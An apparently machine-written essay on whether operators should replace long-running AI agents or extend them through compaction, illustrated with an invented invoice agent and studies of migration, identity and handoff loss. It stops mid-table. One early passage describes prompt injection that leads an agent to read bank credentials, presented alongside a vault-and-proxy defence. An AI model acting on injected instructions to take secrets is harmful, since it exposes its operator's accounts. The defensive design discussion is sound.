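# Replacing Long-Running AI Agents or Extending Them in Place

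## What a long-running agent is made of

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM) pursues a goal by using tools. The LLM reads a description of the situation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or somebody stops it. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

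A long-running agent is one whose work or saved state outlasts a single context window, the limited amount of text a model can read when it produces its next step. Such agents run for hours, weeks or months, and the text of what they have seen and done soon exceeds that limit. Their operator, the person or organisation that runs them, then has two broad options. Extension in place keeps the same agent going, usually by summarising its history. Replacement ends the agent and starts a successor, which receives only what someone deliberately passes on.

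In an invented example, a manufacturer puts an AI agent in charge of supplier invoices for 90 days. The invoice agent reads incoming bills, matches them against purchase orders, pays them through the bank and answers suppliers' emails. It has a monthly budget of $600,000 and one standing rule, an instruction meant to hold for the whole run, that a person must approve any payment above $5,000. The agent also makes promises during the run. On day 13, for example, it tells a packaging supplier that payment for a rush order will arrive by day 35.

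### The parts

The model at the centre of this agent takes in text and produces text. It retains nothing between calls about the invoices it has handled, so any information it needs about earlier work must be in the text it receives. That text includes the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, incoming messages and the results of earlier actions.

Another program, called the harness, has to assemble that text and call the model repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted service for long-running work, the harness is the loop that calls the model and routes its tool requests. Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026), which announces a competing harness, counts storage as part of the harness and concedes that everybody has their own definition. The harness runs the tools and also controls what the model sees, which is where most of the trouble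 with long runs starts.

A tool is anything the model can call to act or look something up. The invoice agent's tools search a mailbox, query the accounting database and order a bank transfer. Anthropic gives every tool the same interface, which takes a name and an input and returns a string of text. Code the model writes runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment the harness can discard. If the sandbox crashes, the harness reports the crash to the model as a failed tool call, and the model can request a new sandbox.

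Bank transfers need credentials, such as passwords and access tokens. Anthropic's first design kept these in the same container as the code the model wrote. An attacker could hide instructions in a document (prompt injection) that got the model to read the credentials from its own environment. The later design keeps the credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. When the agent calls an outside service, a separate proxy fetches the credential and makes the call, so neither the model nor the harness handles it. This separation matters more in long runs. AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up of an Anthropic talk, notes that an unattended agent with access to secrets for ten hours can do more harm if it behaves unsafely.

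A long-running agent also has a memory store and a session log, which keep information about its past. The memory store is a set of files or a database where the agent keeps information between sessions, and it can be as simple as a file called NOTES.md. Anthropic's guide describes a Claude agent that played the video game Pokémon and made maps and running tallies without any prompting about how to organise them. It later read them back to continue training sequences that lasted hours. The session log is an append-only record of every event in the run, which the harness writes and keeps outside the context window. If the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last event. Keeping this full record separate from the notes the agent chose to write also matters to auditors.

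### How a long run fills the window

Suppose the invoice agent handles 40 invoices a day, and each one adds about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the window, including the invoice, the purchase order, a few emails, and the bank's confirmation. That makes 200,000 tokens a day. A window of one million tokens would be full by the end of the fifth day, and by day 90 the full history would be 18 million tokens.

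A model can miss a rule that is in its context window, even before the window is full. Anthropic's guide reports that models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens in the window grows, an effect known as context rot. This happens partly because the model relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens give *n*² pairs, and doubling the text quadruples the pairs over which the model has to spread its attention. Models have also seen more short texts than long ones in training. The guide describes a gradual decline, steeper in some models than in others, but it dates from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, several models ago, and the rate of decline has probably changed since.

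The least disruptive remedy is to clear old tool results. An agent on day 4 rarely needs the raw text of a bank confirmation from day 1, so the harness can delete it and keep the rest of the history.

Compaction goes further. As the window nears its limit, the harness has the model summarise the whole history, then continues the session in a fresh window containing that summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and carries on with the summary plus the five files it used most recently. Nobody knows at that point which details later work will need, and Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose some that turn out to matter. It advises engineers to tune the summarising prompt to capture everything relevant first, and only then to trim. If the harness has kept a session log, the original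 text still exists, but the model will not see it unless something prompts a search.

A context reset clears the context window, and a new agent starts from a handoff note and any files its predecessor saved. This is the lightest form of replacement. It is closer to compaction than the names suggest, since both end with a model reading a short text about a long history. Deciding when a changed agent is still the same agent therefore needs more exact tests. Whether resets or compaction works better can also depend on the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its tasks too early as it approached its context limit, and added resets to the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and the resets had become, in Anthropic's words, "dead weight".

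The operator can also stop the agent without replacing it. That ends the run, but the supplier still expects payment on day 35 and the bank token still works until somebody revokes it.

### How long agents run, and at what work

In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani distinguishes three kinds of long-running agent: those that can complete long tasks; those whose process runs for hours or days, perhaps with thousands of model calls; and those whose identity outlasts any single task. He adds that the three overlap in practice. The invoice agent belongs mainly to the third group, and it is working for only a small part of the time it is on duty.

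ZenML's *Asynchronous Agents and Long-Horizon Task Execution at Scale* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic presentation, reports more than 12 hours of continuous autonomous work, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for models from 2024. Typical jobs are large code changes and extended research projects. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells such agents, and they describe how long a run can last, which may be well above the average.

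A long-running agent's elapsed time is much longer than its working time. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent works only in short bursts. Prakash sees similar opportunities for agents in guiding new customers through a product and in tracking patients' referrals and appointments, work that companies used to skip because it took too much human attention.

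Most long-running agents sleep between bursts of work. In the cycle that Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes, an event starts a session, and the agent does its work, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Incoming events wait in an inbox, because two that reached the agent directly at the same moment could start competing runs, and an invoice agent might then pay one bill twice. Some of these agents therefore begin every piece of work with a nearly empty context window and depend on stored state for everything else. The invoice agent instead keeps one session open from day to day. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, documentation for a platform whose agents can persist for months, calls them "durable identities, not always-on processes". Their saved data and schedules survive a restart, but variables held in working memory do not. Laude Institute's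 *Headlong* (2026) describes an exception, an experimental harness of the same name from the institute and MIT. Its agent never sleeps and keeps generating thoughts even when no message has come in.

Anthropic attributes the recent return of always-on agents partly to better judgement in the models and partly to lower prices. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, and it cost 40% less on typical workloads.

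The "time horizon" that often appears in news about AI progress is different from all of these durations. It grades tasks by how long people take to complete them (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest update of the measure for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model may need much less than a day for a task that takes a person a day, and an agent may spend three weeks on an order that needs an hour of anyone's attention.

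### The state that outlasts a session

A long-running agent carries more than ordinary memory from one session to the next. *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues' (2026) survey of the research, defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. The agent must keep an identity across restarts, own lasting state that it can change, and use that state in later actions. Running continuously is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a program that starts once a day with its records intact qualifies, while one that runs day and night but wipes its state after each request does not.

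The table uses the invoice agent to illustrate the main kinds of lasting state and lists a failure that Ding and colleagues associate with each.

| Kind of state | In the invoice agent | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Memories | "This supplier bills in euros" | The supplier switched to dollars last week |
| Task ledger | Which invoices are new, matched, awaiting approval or paid | An invoice still appears open after someone cancelled it |
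| Permissions | Authority to pay up to 5,000 dollars without asking | A permission for one purpose spreads to another |
| Credentials | The access token for the bank | The token outlives the consent behind it |
| Commitments and outside effects | The promise for day 35; payments already sent | After a restart the agent sends a payment again |
| Audit records | Who approved which payment, and on what evidence | A summary merges several entries and drops their sources |

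The survey also counts shared team records and triggers as parts of an agent. Triggers are stored conditions under which the agent acts unprompted. A wrong memory is usually easy to correct, but once a wrong payment has been sent, people can at best compensate for it.

Ding and colleagues write each item of state as a record with eight fields:

$$s = \langle v, a, c, m, p, r, k, \tau \rangle$$

The promise to the packaging supplier illustrates these fields. The value *v* is the content, "pay by day 35". The authority *a* is whatever entitled the agent to agree to that date, and the scope *c* limits the promise to this supplier and this order. The mutability class *m* determines whether the agent may revise it. The provenance *p* points to the emails of day 13, and the recoverability handle *r* links the promise to any payment that follows from it. The type *k* marks it as a commitment to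 act, rather than evidence or a preference, and *τ* is the time. Most memory systems, according to the survey, represent only *v* explicitly. A one-line summary could likewise keep "pay by day 35" and lose every field that would help a successor judge whether the promise was proper.

Research has also focused on retrieving and writing state. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the operations on state they cover, and a work could count under more than one. Retrieving state appears in 269 works and writing it in 200. Auditing appears in 88, forgetting in 66, and rollback, which means undoing decisions based on a bad record, in 27. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires. Authority is the property of state that the fewest works address, at 72.

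The paper presents these numbers as scoping estimates, not a census. A careless search is unlikely to explain the imbalance, because most of the search rounds specifically targeted work on governance, rollback and deletion. A second person coded 236 of the works blind, with agreement of 0.82 on the operations. The count covers research literature, so it doesn't show how companies' private systems behave.

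Much of what an agent stores is disposable, and overwriting a stale preference is easier than building machinery to reverse it. Ding and colleagues accept that the neglect is sensible where state is short-lived. Their argument applies when an agent both keeps its state and can do damage with it, as when it holds a bank token for 90 days.

### The choice on day 30

By day 30 the invoice agent's full history has reached six million tokens. Its harness has compacted the session seven times, once at the end of every fourth day. The agent's promise to the packaging supplier falls due in five days. The session has been summarized four times since the agent made that promise, and nobody has checked that the latest summary still includes it. The rule about payments above 5,000 dollars has applied throughout, and a new month's budget is about to begin.

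The operator can extend the agent in place for the remaining 60 days, with its summaries as they are, including any omissions or distortions. Or the operator can replace it now by having it write a handoff note, revoking its access to the bank, and starting a successor with the note, the task ledger and as much of the memory store as seems trustworthy. Putting off the decision extends the agent by default, because the harness will compact the session again on day 32.

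## When a changed agent counts as the same agent

Whichever option the operator picks on day 30, an agent will be paying invoices on day 31. Whether it is the same agent depends on what has to carry over for it to count as the same. The answer affects whether anyone will keep the promise to the packaging supplier, whether old test results still apply, and whether the bank token should keep working.

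### Eight ways to carry on

Restarting an agent starts its process again in the same setting after a crash or a stop. Resuming reopens a saved session or an unfinished task. Anthropic's software for building agents saves the conversation for this purpose, but not the files the agent worked on. A developer can copy the saved session to another machine, though Anthropic says that passing the results into a fresh session is often more robust.

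Compaction and context resets shorten the text the model sees. Migration changes the model, the harness or the host (the machine the agent runs on).

Rollback returns some of the agent's records to an earlier point. In Claude Code, a user can restore the files, the conversation or both, but Anthropic warns that restoring does not undo file changes the agent made through shell commands. Payments are even harder to undo. If the operator rolled the whole invoice agent back to day 12, its ledger would list bills it paid after that day as unpaid, although the money had already left the bank.

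He and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, therefore treat rollback as a new step forward. They describe a control program that decides which version of an agent's state is the official one. If *X* is the state and Γ is the record of who may do what, then, leaving out a step that converts old file formats, a restoration gives

$$X' = \mathrm{Restore}_m(X_{\text{now}}, X_{\text{old}}), \qquad \Gamma' = \Gamma_{\text{now}}$$

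The mask *m* selects which records return to their old values, and the rest stay as they are. Permissions always stay current, so a bank token that the operator revoked on day 20 remains revoked after a return to day 12.

Replication starts several processes from the same saved state. A fork copies the history, and the copy then continues separately. In Anthropic's software, the fork gets its own ID, but both branches can work in the same folder, so a file that one branch edits also changes for the other. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, use "fork" more strictly, for a copy with its own identity, private memory and governance.

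| Operation | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Saved state, model, harness and host | The running process, and anything held only in working memory |
| Resume | The saved conversation or task | The process that continues it |
| Compaction | The session, its files and its permissions | Older text in the window, which gives way to a summary |
| Context reset | Saved files and whatever the handoff note contains | The whole context window |
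| Migration | Identity record, memory and code | Model, harness, host or chat channel |
| Rollback | Everything outside the restored records, including payments already sent | Chosen files, memories or messages |
| Replication | The same saved state in every copy | The number of running processes |
| Fork | The history up to the split | Everything after the split, and the ID |

### The agent as identity, memory and body

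Zhao and Zhao write the part of an agent that has to persist as

$$\mathcal{P}_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t)$$

*I* is the identity record of the agent's name, relationships and values. *M* is the agent's private memory, including unfinished work. *B*, the body, is its versioned code, prompts, tools, policies and tests. The invoice agent's task ledger belongs to *M*, and so does the promise to the supplier if the agent has saved it. The rule about payments above $5,000 belongs to *B* if it is in the operator's instructions. The model, harness and host form a separate group that the operator can swap, and the accounts the agent uses to send messages form another.

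A successor with the right *I*, *M* and *B* still needs a traceable descent from its predecessor and the authority to continue. If *v* stands for a version, a pure migration satisfies

$$v_I(t+1) = v_I(t), \qquad v_M(t) \preceq v_M(t+1), \qquad v_B(t+1) = v_B(t)$$

The sign ⪯ means that an auditor can trace the new memory back to the old. Memory may therefore grow during a move, while identity and body stay fixed unless somebody separately approves a change. Zhao and Zhao expand this into six invariants, conditions that every valid migration must meet:

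1. Identity: the identity record and the agent's recorded ancestry carry over.
2. Memory: memory and unfinished work continue from the old versions, and nothing silently resets them.
3. Body: the agent runs the same revision of its code, prompts and tools.
4. Authority: at most one cooperating process may act for the agent.
5. Capability: any ability the agent gains or loses is visible, and nobody mistakes it for a change of identity.
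6. Self-description: the names of hosts, processes and accounts do not overwrite the agent's own.

If an invoice agent moves to a new host that cannot reach the mailbox, the capability condition requires it to report the gap and stop the affected work. If the new host has more access than the old one, that alone does not entitle the agent to use it.

The condition on self-description matters because agents do confuse these names. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave 16 invented identities to three model configurations and asked each of the 48 resulting agents for a short self-portrait. Only 14 gave their installed name, while 39 gave the label of the software body. All 48 gave the right name when asked for it directly. Because the results depended heavily on the wording of the request and the study took one answer per condition, it is better evidence that the confusion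 happens than of how often it happens. The study also compared separately installed agents and did not follow any agent through a migration.

The migration itself has six phases:

1. Quiesce and fence. Stop taking new invoices, finish or cancel current ones, and make systems refuse further actions from the old process.
2. Checkpoint. Record the versions of identity, memory and body, along with all pending work.
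3. Validate. Check the saved files and their ancestry, and confirm that the new setting has the tools the agent needs.
4. Bind. Connect the new model, host, accounts and credentials.
5. Rehydrate. Load the saved state and open fresh sessions, without accepting work yet.
6. Verify and resume. Run the checks, grant authority to the new process, settle any action whose outcome is unclear, and continue the same tasks.

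Once the new process is active, the old one stays fenced even if it reconnects. If the two are on different machines, however, this protection depends on the operator confirming that no other copy is active before reviving the old one. Fencing also works only on copies that comply with it. A stolen copy with a working bank token would not comply, and stopping it would take action at the bank or another outside service.

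Zhao and Zhao tried the method on Enoch, their own agent software. One agent already in use moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, to Claude Code, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory, body revision and 22 past task IDs stayed intact, though it had no unfinished work at the time. In a separate test, a model on the laptop put four records into a standard form, and after the move a model on the desktop added them up correctly.

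A more controlled study sent small arithmetic tasks from Codex to another AI system, Muse, and back. After one qualifying run, all five round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five control runs in which the task wasn't moved. In a further run, the experimenters killed the first Muse worker before it replied. A second worker resumed the task from its checkpoint and completed it exactly once, and the software rejected a late reply carrying the first worker's request number.

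These results support only the modest claim that an agent's records can survive a change of model, harness and host. The tasks needed no tools, a person relayed the requests to Muse, and nobody could confirm which model Muse was using. Zhao and Zhao did not count an earlier pilot, which had needed an operator's help to recover. The tests don't show whether a migrated invoice agent would deal with suppliers as it did before, or what would happen if its process died halfway through a bank transfer.

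### The agent as model plus harness

Engineers commonly define an agent by what is running now. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) gives the definition "Agent = Model + Harness". Anthropic likewise holds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. This definition suits testing. Trivedy points out that Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower on one coding benchmark in Claude Code than in other harnesses, so an operator who has tested one pairing of model and harness can't assume the result holds for another.

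The two accounts are closer than they look, because they use "harness" differently. Trivedy counts everything except the model as harness, including the prompts, files and memory, so his harness covers most of what Zhao and Zhao call memory and body. They still disagree about the model. Zhao and Zhao accept that the model and harness strongly determine what an agent can do at any moment, and deny only that they make it the same agent a month later. Trivedy wrote his formula for people building agents and gave no rule for tracking one over time. If the formula were used as such a rule, every model upgrade would create a new agent.

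### Four hard cases

Suppose the compaction on day 32 leaves the invoice agent with a single paragraph about its first month. The model and harness are unchanged, so on the everyday view it is the same agent. It is also the same agent on Zhao and Zhao's (*I*, *M*, *B*) account, which treats a conversation as raw evidence that becomes memory only when the agent saves it. If the agent never saved the promise to the packaging supplier, compaction can erase the promise without breaking the memory condition. Zhao and Zhao could fairly answer that the mistake was not saving it on day 13. Still, an operator relying on either account would not be alerted to the loss on day 32.

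A reset that passes on the whole log raises the opposite difficulty. At the end of day 4 the log holds 800,000 tokens, which fits in the window. A successor running on the same model could read everything its predecessor had in view, and would be about as likely to take any given next step as the predecessor would have been. It might lack some of the model's earlier reasoning, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* treats separately from the visible messages. Even if we call this successor a new agent, it would know almost everything its predecessor knew. By day 30 the log is six times the size of the window, so a successor can search it but cannot read it all at once.

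If the developer retires the model and the operator connects a new one to the agent's intact memory, the everyday view is that a new agent has begun, while Zhao and Zhao would call this a migration of the old one. Philosophers disagree in a similar way. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. According to Loi's summary in *This Is So Claude!* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin hold that a change of model breaks the continuity of such an entity even if the conversation goes on.

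Loi adds that a recognisable character is separate from whatever has it. Two models can share a manner, and an agent can change its manner and still be the same agent. Suppliers might therefore not notice from the emails that the model has changed. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare gradual changes of weights, prompt and context to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship as its planks are replaced one by one. They say that appealing to psychological continuity does not settle how much change an agent can survive. The operator does not need a threshold here, because either way the new model needs fresh tests and the supplier still expects payment on day 35.

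The last case is one memory copied into two running processes. Both have the same model and harness and the same *I*, *M* and *B*, and both know that the packaging supplier is waiting. If both have access to the bank, the supplier may receive two payments. Comparing the copies cannot show which one is entitled to pay. He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, prove this in general. Let *c*₊ be an authorised claim to succeed an agent and *c*₋ an unauthorised one, and suppose that both come with the same visible state *y*. For any test *T* that looks only at the state,

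$$\Pr[T(y)=\text{valid} \mid c_+] = \Pr[T(y)=\text{valid} \mid c_-]$$

If an impostor and the rightful successor give a test the same input, a test that never accepts the impostor never accepts the successor either. This rules out a class of checks, including quizzes about the agent's past. In He and Yu's synthetic cases, a check on how similar the states looked accepted 60% of the invalid successions. They built those cases to show differences between the methods, so the figure doesn't measure how often impostors would succeed in practice.

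Arbel and colleagues would count the copies in two ways. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible person, and both copies trace back to the same manufacturer. "Thick" identity sorts AIs by their goals, so two copies pursuing the same goal might count as a single agent. Neither way of counting prevents a double payment, so somebody still has to give one copy the right to pay and take that right from the other.

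### Whether compaction is already a replacement

Anthropic speaks of "the same agent" after a compaction and "a fresh agent" after a context reset. There is a simple argument against drawing the line there:

1. The model retains nothing between calls, so all the agent knows about its past is the text in its context window.
2. Compaction discards that text and starts a new window from a summary.
3. A context reset discards it too, and starts a new window from a handoff note.
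4. The two operations do not differ in any other way that bears on whether the agent survives.
5. A context reset replaces the agent.

Therefore, compaction replaces the agent as well.

If a summary leaves out the promise to the supplier, the model has no reason to look for it, even if a record still exists. This answers the objection to the first premise that an agent can look things up. After Claude Code summarizes a conversation, the original messages stay in the transcript, and Anthropic notes that the model can still refer to them. A memory store serves the same purpose.

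Compaction can keep some of the original text. Anthropic's current tools let a developer keep the latest messages word for word and, under certain conditions, the model's reasoning about them. OpenAI's version produces an encrypted item, unreadable to people, that carries forward earlier state and reasoning, and it may also keep some of the original messages. These features mostly preserve recent material, so the emails from day 13 are unlikely to be among the messages kept on day 30.

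One objection to the third premise is that a handoff note does a different job from a summary, and some evidence supports this. Anthropic found that compaction alone did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from finishing too early, whereas resets did. That would be hard to explain if the two operations gave the model equivalent text. However, the difference may lie only in how people usually write the two texts, since a developer could write a summary in the form of a handoff note.

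I expect most operators to object to the fourth premise because it ignores permissions. Compaction happens within one session and doesn't change the bank token. A reset can come with a new ID, a new token and a new person in charge. These changes give an auditor a clear boundary between two agents, which is a good reason to treat such a reset differently from compaction. But the premise holds for the many resets that change none of these things.

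Finally, Zhao and Zhao would reject the fifth premise. They expect a new session after every migration, and they hold that the agent survives the migration as long as its identity, memory, body and authority carry over. Someone who agrees with them can accept that compaction is like a light reset and conclude that neither replaces the agent.

The argument therefore works only if the agent is identified with the text in its context window, excluding its saved memory and permissions. Even so, it gives the operator a reason to read a compaction summary as carefully as a handoff note. On day 32, the operator would check that the summary mentions the payment due on day 35.

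### Text, state and authority

"Same agent" can refer to three kinds of continuity. Continuity of text means that the model can still read what it read before. Continuity of state means that the saved records carry on from their earlier versions. Continuity of authority means that this process, and no other, has the right to go on acting for the agent. Any of them can hold without the others. A compacted agent keeps its authority and saved state but loses most of its text, while an unauthorised copy can have all the text and state but no right to act. An operator can also give a new agent the right to pay invoices without giving it any information about the past month.

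Software can carry over the name of a tool without carrying over access to it. When OpenAI's automatic compaction shortens a conversation that uses an outside tool server, it saves the server's label, but the developer has to supply the address and credentials again.

The operator therefore has to specify which kind of continuity matters for each part of the job. The promise to the packaging supplier needs continuity of state, so it should be recorded in the task ledger, where it does not depend on a summary. Bank transfers need continuity of authority, with exactly one process able to pay at any time. Continuity of text matters most when nobody has yet worked out what to save, as in an unresolved dispute with a supplier over a damaged delivery. If such a dispute is still open on day 30, the operator has a reason to wait until it ends before replacing the agent.

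## What is lost when a successor takes over

Suppose the operator replaces the invoice agent on day 30 anyway, while the dispute over the damaged delivery is still open. By then the agent may have worked out on its own how this supplier handles claims. It has a draft claim, two unanswered emails and a carrier's report that it has read but not yet used. It has also paid for the pallets that arrived intact. Its successor could lack this understanding of the supplier, not know how far the claim has got, or pay for the intact pallets again. These failures have different causes, and a better handoff note fixes only some of them.

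### Knowledge the predecessor worked out

When a successor doesn't know something useful, its predecessor may have left it out of its handover note or never known it. These cases are hard to tell apart in real work because nobody can observe what the predecessor knew. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by building 56 small text-based worlds with rules that the experimenter knows and the agent has to discover.

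An agent plays a world in "lives". In each life, it reads a text screen, replies with one to five short actions and reads the next screen, until it runs out of moves, triggers a rule that ends the life, or reaches a goal it hasn't been told about. Five marks on the screen show its progress, and the highest mark it reaches is its score. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, with no on-screen explanation of its rules. Two of the lamps show how the agent must set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one other move in between. If the agent doesn't complete the operation correctly within three moves, the life ends.

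Every world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and consecutive lives always use different versions. Copying the solution from one version to another works at most 5% of the time, so a useful note has to contain the rules. The designer's statement of the rules is at most 300 characters long, and with it the weakest of the six models in the study reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without it.

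The main comparison is between one agent that plays eight lives in a single conversation and a chain of eight agents that play one life each. Each agent in the chain inherits a note of at most 300 characters, plays, and writes a note for the next agent. Two further chains help find the cause of any difference.

| Condition | What the player knows about earlier lives | What the writer of the note can read |
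|---|---|---|
| Memory | Everything, because the same agent played them | No note |
| Record relay | The screens and actions of every earlier life | No note |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and the record of every life so far |
| Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life |

Two single-life conditions mark the ends of the scale: an agent that knows nothing, and one that has the designer's note. All four sequences face the same versions in the same order. If *M*, *F*, *C* and *R* are the average scores in lives 5 to 8 for the four rows, from top to bottom, then

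$$M-R = (M-F) + (F-C) + (C-R)$$

The difference *M* − *F* is the loss from changing the agent. *F* − *C* is the loss from compressing the history once, and *C* − *R* is the further loss from writing each note from the previous one.

All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent, losing between 19% and 48% of the single agent's gain over an uninformed player. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent reached the goal in 74% of its later lives and the chain in 57%. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain scored about as well as the single agent had in its fourth life. For the other two, it matched the single agent after 2.5 and 3 lives. Scores in the chain were still rising in the last life, so the notes slowed learning but did not stop it.

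Liu ran all four conditions with three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where its loss was largest. The table shows the parts of that loss in marks out of five.

| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

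A fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the original agent, even though the record left out the original agent's reasoning. With GPT-6 Astra, the fresh agents did slightly better. This weakens a common argument for extension, that only the agent that was there can use the history properly.

Letting the writer read the full record, with the same 300-character limit, recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40%, probably because a weaker model is also worse at summarising a long record. Liu picked these worlds for their large losses, so the absolute figures are likely high. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost.

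### Why summaries of summaries fail

Suppose one supplier's invoices fail to match their purchase orders on days 3, 11 and 19. Each time, the goods came from the supplier's second warehouse, which bills under a different tax number. On day 3 the invoice agent corrects the mismatch and assumes it was a typing error. The summary at the end of day 4 mentions the correction but not the warehouse, which seemed irrelevant. The next summary, on day 8, leaves out the correction too. The day 11 correction is lost in the same way, so the agent treats the mismatch on day 19 as the first of its kind. Anyone who read the session log could compare the three cases and find the cause.

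Liu's explanation is that a note records only what its writer has already worked out. A rule that takes several lives to recognise exists at first only as scattered observations. The writer doesn't know they matter and leaves them out, so the next agent has nothing to compare its own observations with.

The contents of the notes fit this account. The rules of the 56 worlds break down into 323 facts, and a separate model checked which of them each note stated correctly. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that one note stated correctly was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. On 12 worlds, including the ten with the highest losses, access to the full record raised the share of facts that later notes stated correctly from 24% to 47%.

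Better instructions to the writer made little difference. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with ordinary 300-character notes, 1.98 when the writer had to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when the writer had to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out or left open. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters brought the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations its writer cannot yet explain. An operator who can't give the writer the full record should therefore allow a longer note before refining the wording of the request.

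Stronger models still lose marks when a successor takes over. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks in worlds that its single agent solved within two lives, but 1.01 in those it solved after the fourth life or not at all. The weaker models lost most in worlds that the strongest ones found easy. Models therefore lose most on what they can only just learn, and the loss will probably move to harder problems as models improve. Liu does not claim that the loss would be the same size in real work as in these small worlds.

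All of this can happen without a change of agent. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, describes the usual arrangement, in which each compaction summarises the previous summary and whatever has happened since. The invoice agent's summary from day 28 is the seventh in this chain. The agent has been in place since day 1, but it has only the details of day 3 that remain after seven rounds of summarising, unless it searches the log or its saved files.

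*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on repeated compaction. The researchers ran the model MiniMax-M3 on 147 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through software commands. At 590 points where the harness was about to compact the history, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue with either the recent events in full or an updated summary. With the summary, the agent's next action produced an error about 11 percentage points more often. From the second action on, the agent also repeated earlier commands more often.

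The summaries made it harder for the agent to tell how far it had got in the task. In a separate test with a very small context window, Min and colleagues examined the point at which an agent was about to finish. It stopped in 67% of samples with the full history, but in only 45% with a summary. Compaction did more harm on tasks that needed more steps. Deleting the oldest text worked as well as summarising it, or slightly better, except at the smallest window.

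That last result would not hold everywhere. AppWorld agents can look up old information again, and their context windows held at most 16,000 tokens, so each summary had to be far shorter than the invoice agent's. Min and colleagues also improved their results by tuning the instructions for the summary. This is compatible with Liu's findings, because the writer in AppWorld had already seen which steps were complete and only had to present them better. In Liu's worlds the writer often hadn't worked out the rule, so no instruction could make it write the rule down.

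Repeated summaries can also make plans look like facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps. After compaction, an agent cannot tell a plan that the summariser made up from something it learned through its tools. "Settle the claim for $3,000" might be the supplier's offer or an idea the model had on day 24. The paper proposes checking each entry against the tool results and removing those that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations. An invoice agent would first need to record its promises elsewhere, because they begin as decisions and could be removed too.

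Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This would help an agent that stays in place as much as a successor. The worst arrangement would be to replace the invoice agent on day 30 and have it write the handoff note using only what is in its context window. The successor would then start from the eighth summary in the chain, without the two days of recent events that its predecessor could still read in full.

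The invoice agent's log no longer fits in the context window, so reading the whole record is harder than it was in the experiment. The operator could split the log into parts, have a model summarise each one, and combine the results. That puts two layers of summary between the successor and the events of day 3, instead of eight. This process could still miss a pattern spread across several parts, so it would be worth searching the log separately for recurring exceptions. Standing rules pass through the same summaries, but the operator already knows them and can restate them in full.

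### Work left half done

To continue the dispute over the damaged pallets, a successor mainly needs to know what has already happened and what comes next. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much effort it takes a successor to find this out for itself. They used 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check the solution. An agent running the model Qwen began each task, and they interrupted it after its first change to the code, after its first test result following a change, and, if a test had failed, after its next change. This gave 181 handoff points.

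At each point the successor received the same files and problem description. The handoff added either nothing, the predecessor's full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields. Across three successor models, this made 2,172 takeovers. Each cell in the table gives the median number of events (the successor's actions and their results), followed by the share of tasks it solved.

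| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
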